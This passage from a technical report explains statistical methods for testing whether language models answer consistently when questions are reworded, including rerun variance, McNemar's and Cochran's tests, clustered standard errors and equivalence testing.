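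How much rerun variation matters depends on what the tester measures. On creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that differences between runs of the same model and prompt accounted for 10% to 34% of the total variation. On reasoning tests, *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% of the variation to reruns, but that figure seems to cover only differences in the overall scores of runs. Gains on some questions that are cancelled out by losses on others would fall within the quarter of the variation that *ReasonBENCH* leaves unexplained.

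Thomas and Thomas repeated their test, running each item eight times at temperature 0.7. They counted a flip as systematic if the model got the reworded theorem right in no more than a quarter of the runs. Haiku flipped systematically on 35.4% of the theorems it knew, and including less regular flips raised the figure only to 37.5%. Chance therefore explains very little of Haiku's inconsistency. They also write that Haiku's margin of error, 22.9% to 50.0%, doesn't overlap with any other model's, but it does overlap with the 8.2% to 30.6% they give for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. This makes the evidence that Haiku is less consistent than R1 weaker than they suggest, especially as R1's figure comes from a single run.

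### A test with repeated runs

A better test runs every version of every item several times. For example, 200 items with five versions each and four runs per version would need 4,000 responses. The tester can then split the variance into three parts:

total = variation between items + variation between versions of an item + variation between runs of a version

The average of four runs still includes some random variation, so testers must subtract a quarter of the run variance from the variance between version averages to isolate the effect of wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds that more items, prompts and runs reduce noise only within one design. They don't measure the effect of changing the temperature or scoring method, so testers should vary those separately.

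A few runs per version are usually enough. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers a model whose chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two runs per question reduce the variance of the model's average score by a third, four by a half, and six by five ninths. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

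Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to make results steadier. At temperature zero, a model that would answer a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time always gets it right, and one that would answer correctly 40% of the time always gets it wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions. It also tests the model at a setting its users may not have.

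### Paired tests

The versions should also be compared item by item, because the same items are hard in every version and this shared difficulty cancels out when scores are subtracted. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that this pairing can make much smaller differences detectable when two models are compared on HumanEval's 164 problems. When accuracy is near 50%, a difference must be about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level without pairing, and 8 points with it. Also averaging over repeated runs lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

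McNemar's test is the simplest paired test for right and wrong answers. It uses only the items that changed, with *b* going from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the true accuracy is the same in both versions, χ² exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. If 20 answers change from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, χ² is 144/28 ≈ 5.1, which is good evidence that the rewording lowered accuracy. Romanou and colleagues used this test to confirm that step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate (χ² = 788).

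Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to three or more versions. If G_j is the number of right answers in version *j*, and L_i is the number of versions of item *i* that the model gets right, then for *k* versions:

Q = (k − 1) · (k·ΣG_j² − (ΣG_j)²) / (k·ΣL_i − ΣL_i²)

Both tests detect a change in accuracy, not inconsistency. In the ten-item example near the start of this report, the model got seven items right in each of the three versions, so Q is zero even though the model's answers changed on four items.

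A tester can check for inconsistency by applying McNemar's test to changes in the answers. The tester takes one run of the original wording as the reference and records, for each item, whether the answer changed in a second run of the same wording and whether it changed in a run of the rewording. If 12 items changed only in the second run and 30 only after rewording, then χ² = 18²/42 = 7.7, so rewording changed more answers than chance would explain.

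Testing many versions also produces false alarms. Testing eight models on 15 perturbations each takes 120 tests, and about six would be significant at the 5% level even if no perturbation had any effect. One remedy is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, as Thomas and Thomas propose for separate tests of 103 theorems.

### Intervals that treat the item as the unit

Different versions of the same question should not be counted as independent questions when calculating a margin of error. Suppose a tester asks 100 questions in ten versions each, and a model gets every version of 80 questions right and every version of the other 20 wrong. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a margin of error of 2.5 points. The correct margin is 7.8 points, because the tester has only learned about 100 questions.

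The remedy is to cluster by item. When every item has the same number of answers, the tester can average each item's results first and calculate the standard error from those averages:

standard error = √(variance of the item averages / number of items)

The same formula works for the effect of a rewording if each item contributes the difference between its average scores in the two versions. Miller found that clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which asks the same 250 maths problems in ten languages, much as a robustness test asks one question in several wordings. Clustering also tripled the standard error on DROP, where many questions share a passage. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does both paired and clustered analyses.

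Another way to get confidence intervals is to repeatedly draw random samples of items, with replacement, and recalculate the score each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, keeping all the paraphrases of each question together. It also runs the full analysis on two samples from the same model. Since there is no true difference between them, a reported difference means something in the method is wrong.

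The number of items limits what any of these tests can show. Thomas and Thomas estimate that a worst-case score of about 75% has a margin of error of 12 points with 50 theorems, 8 with 100 and 6 with 200. Their test used 50 theorems, which is enough to distinguish Haiku's 50% from DeepSeek V3's 82%, but six of the other seven models scored between 74% and 82%, too close to rank.

A small sample can also make a fragile model look robust, because a test may find no significant difference only because it had too few items. To show that a model is consistent, the tester has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, such as 2 points, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. An estimated drop of 1 point with a margin of error of 4 points would not meet this standard, even though the drop isn't significantly different from zero.
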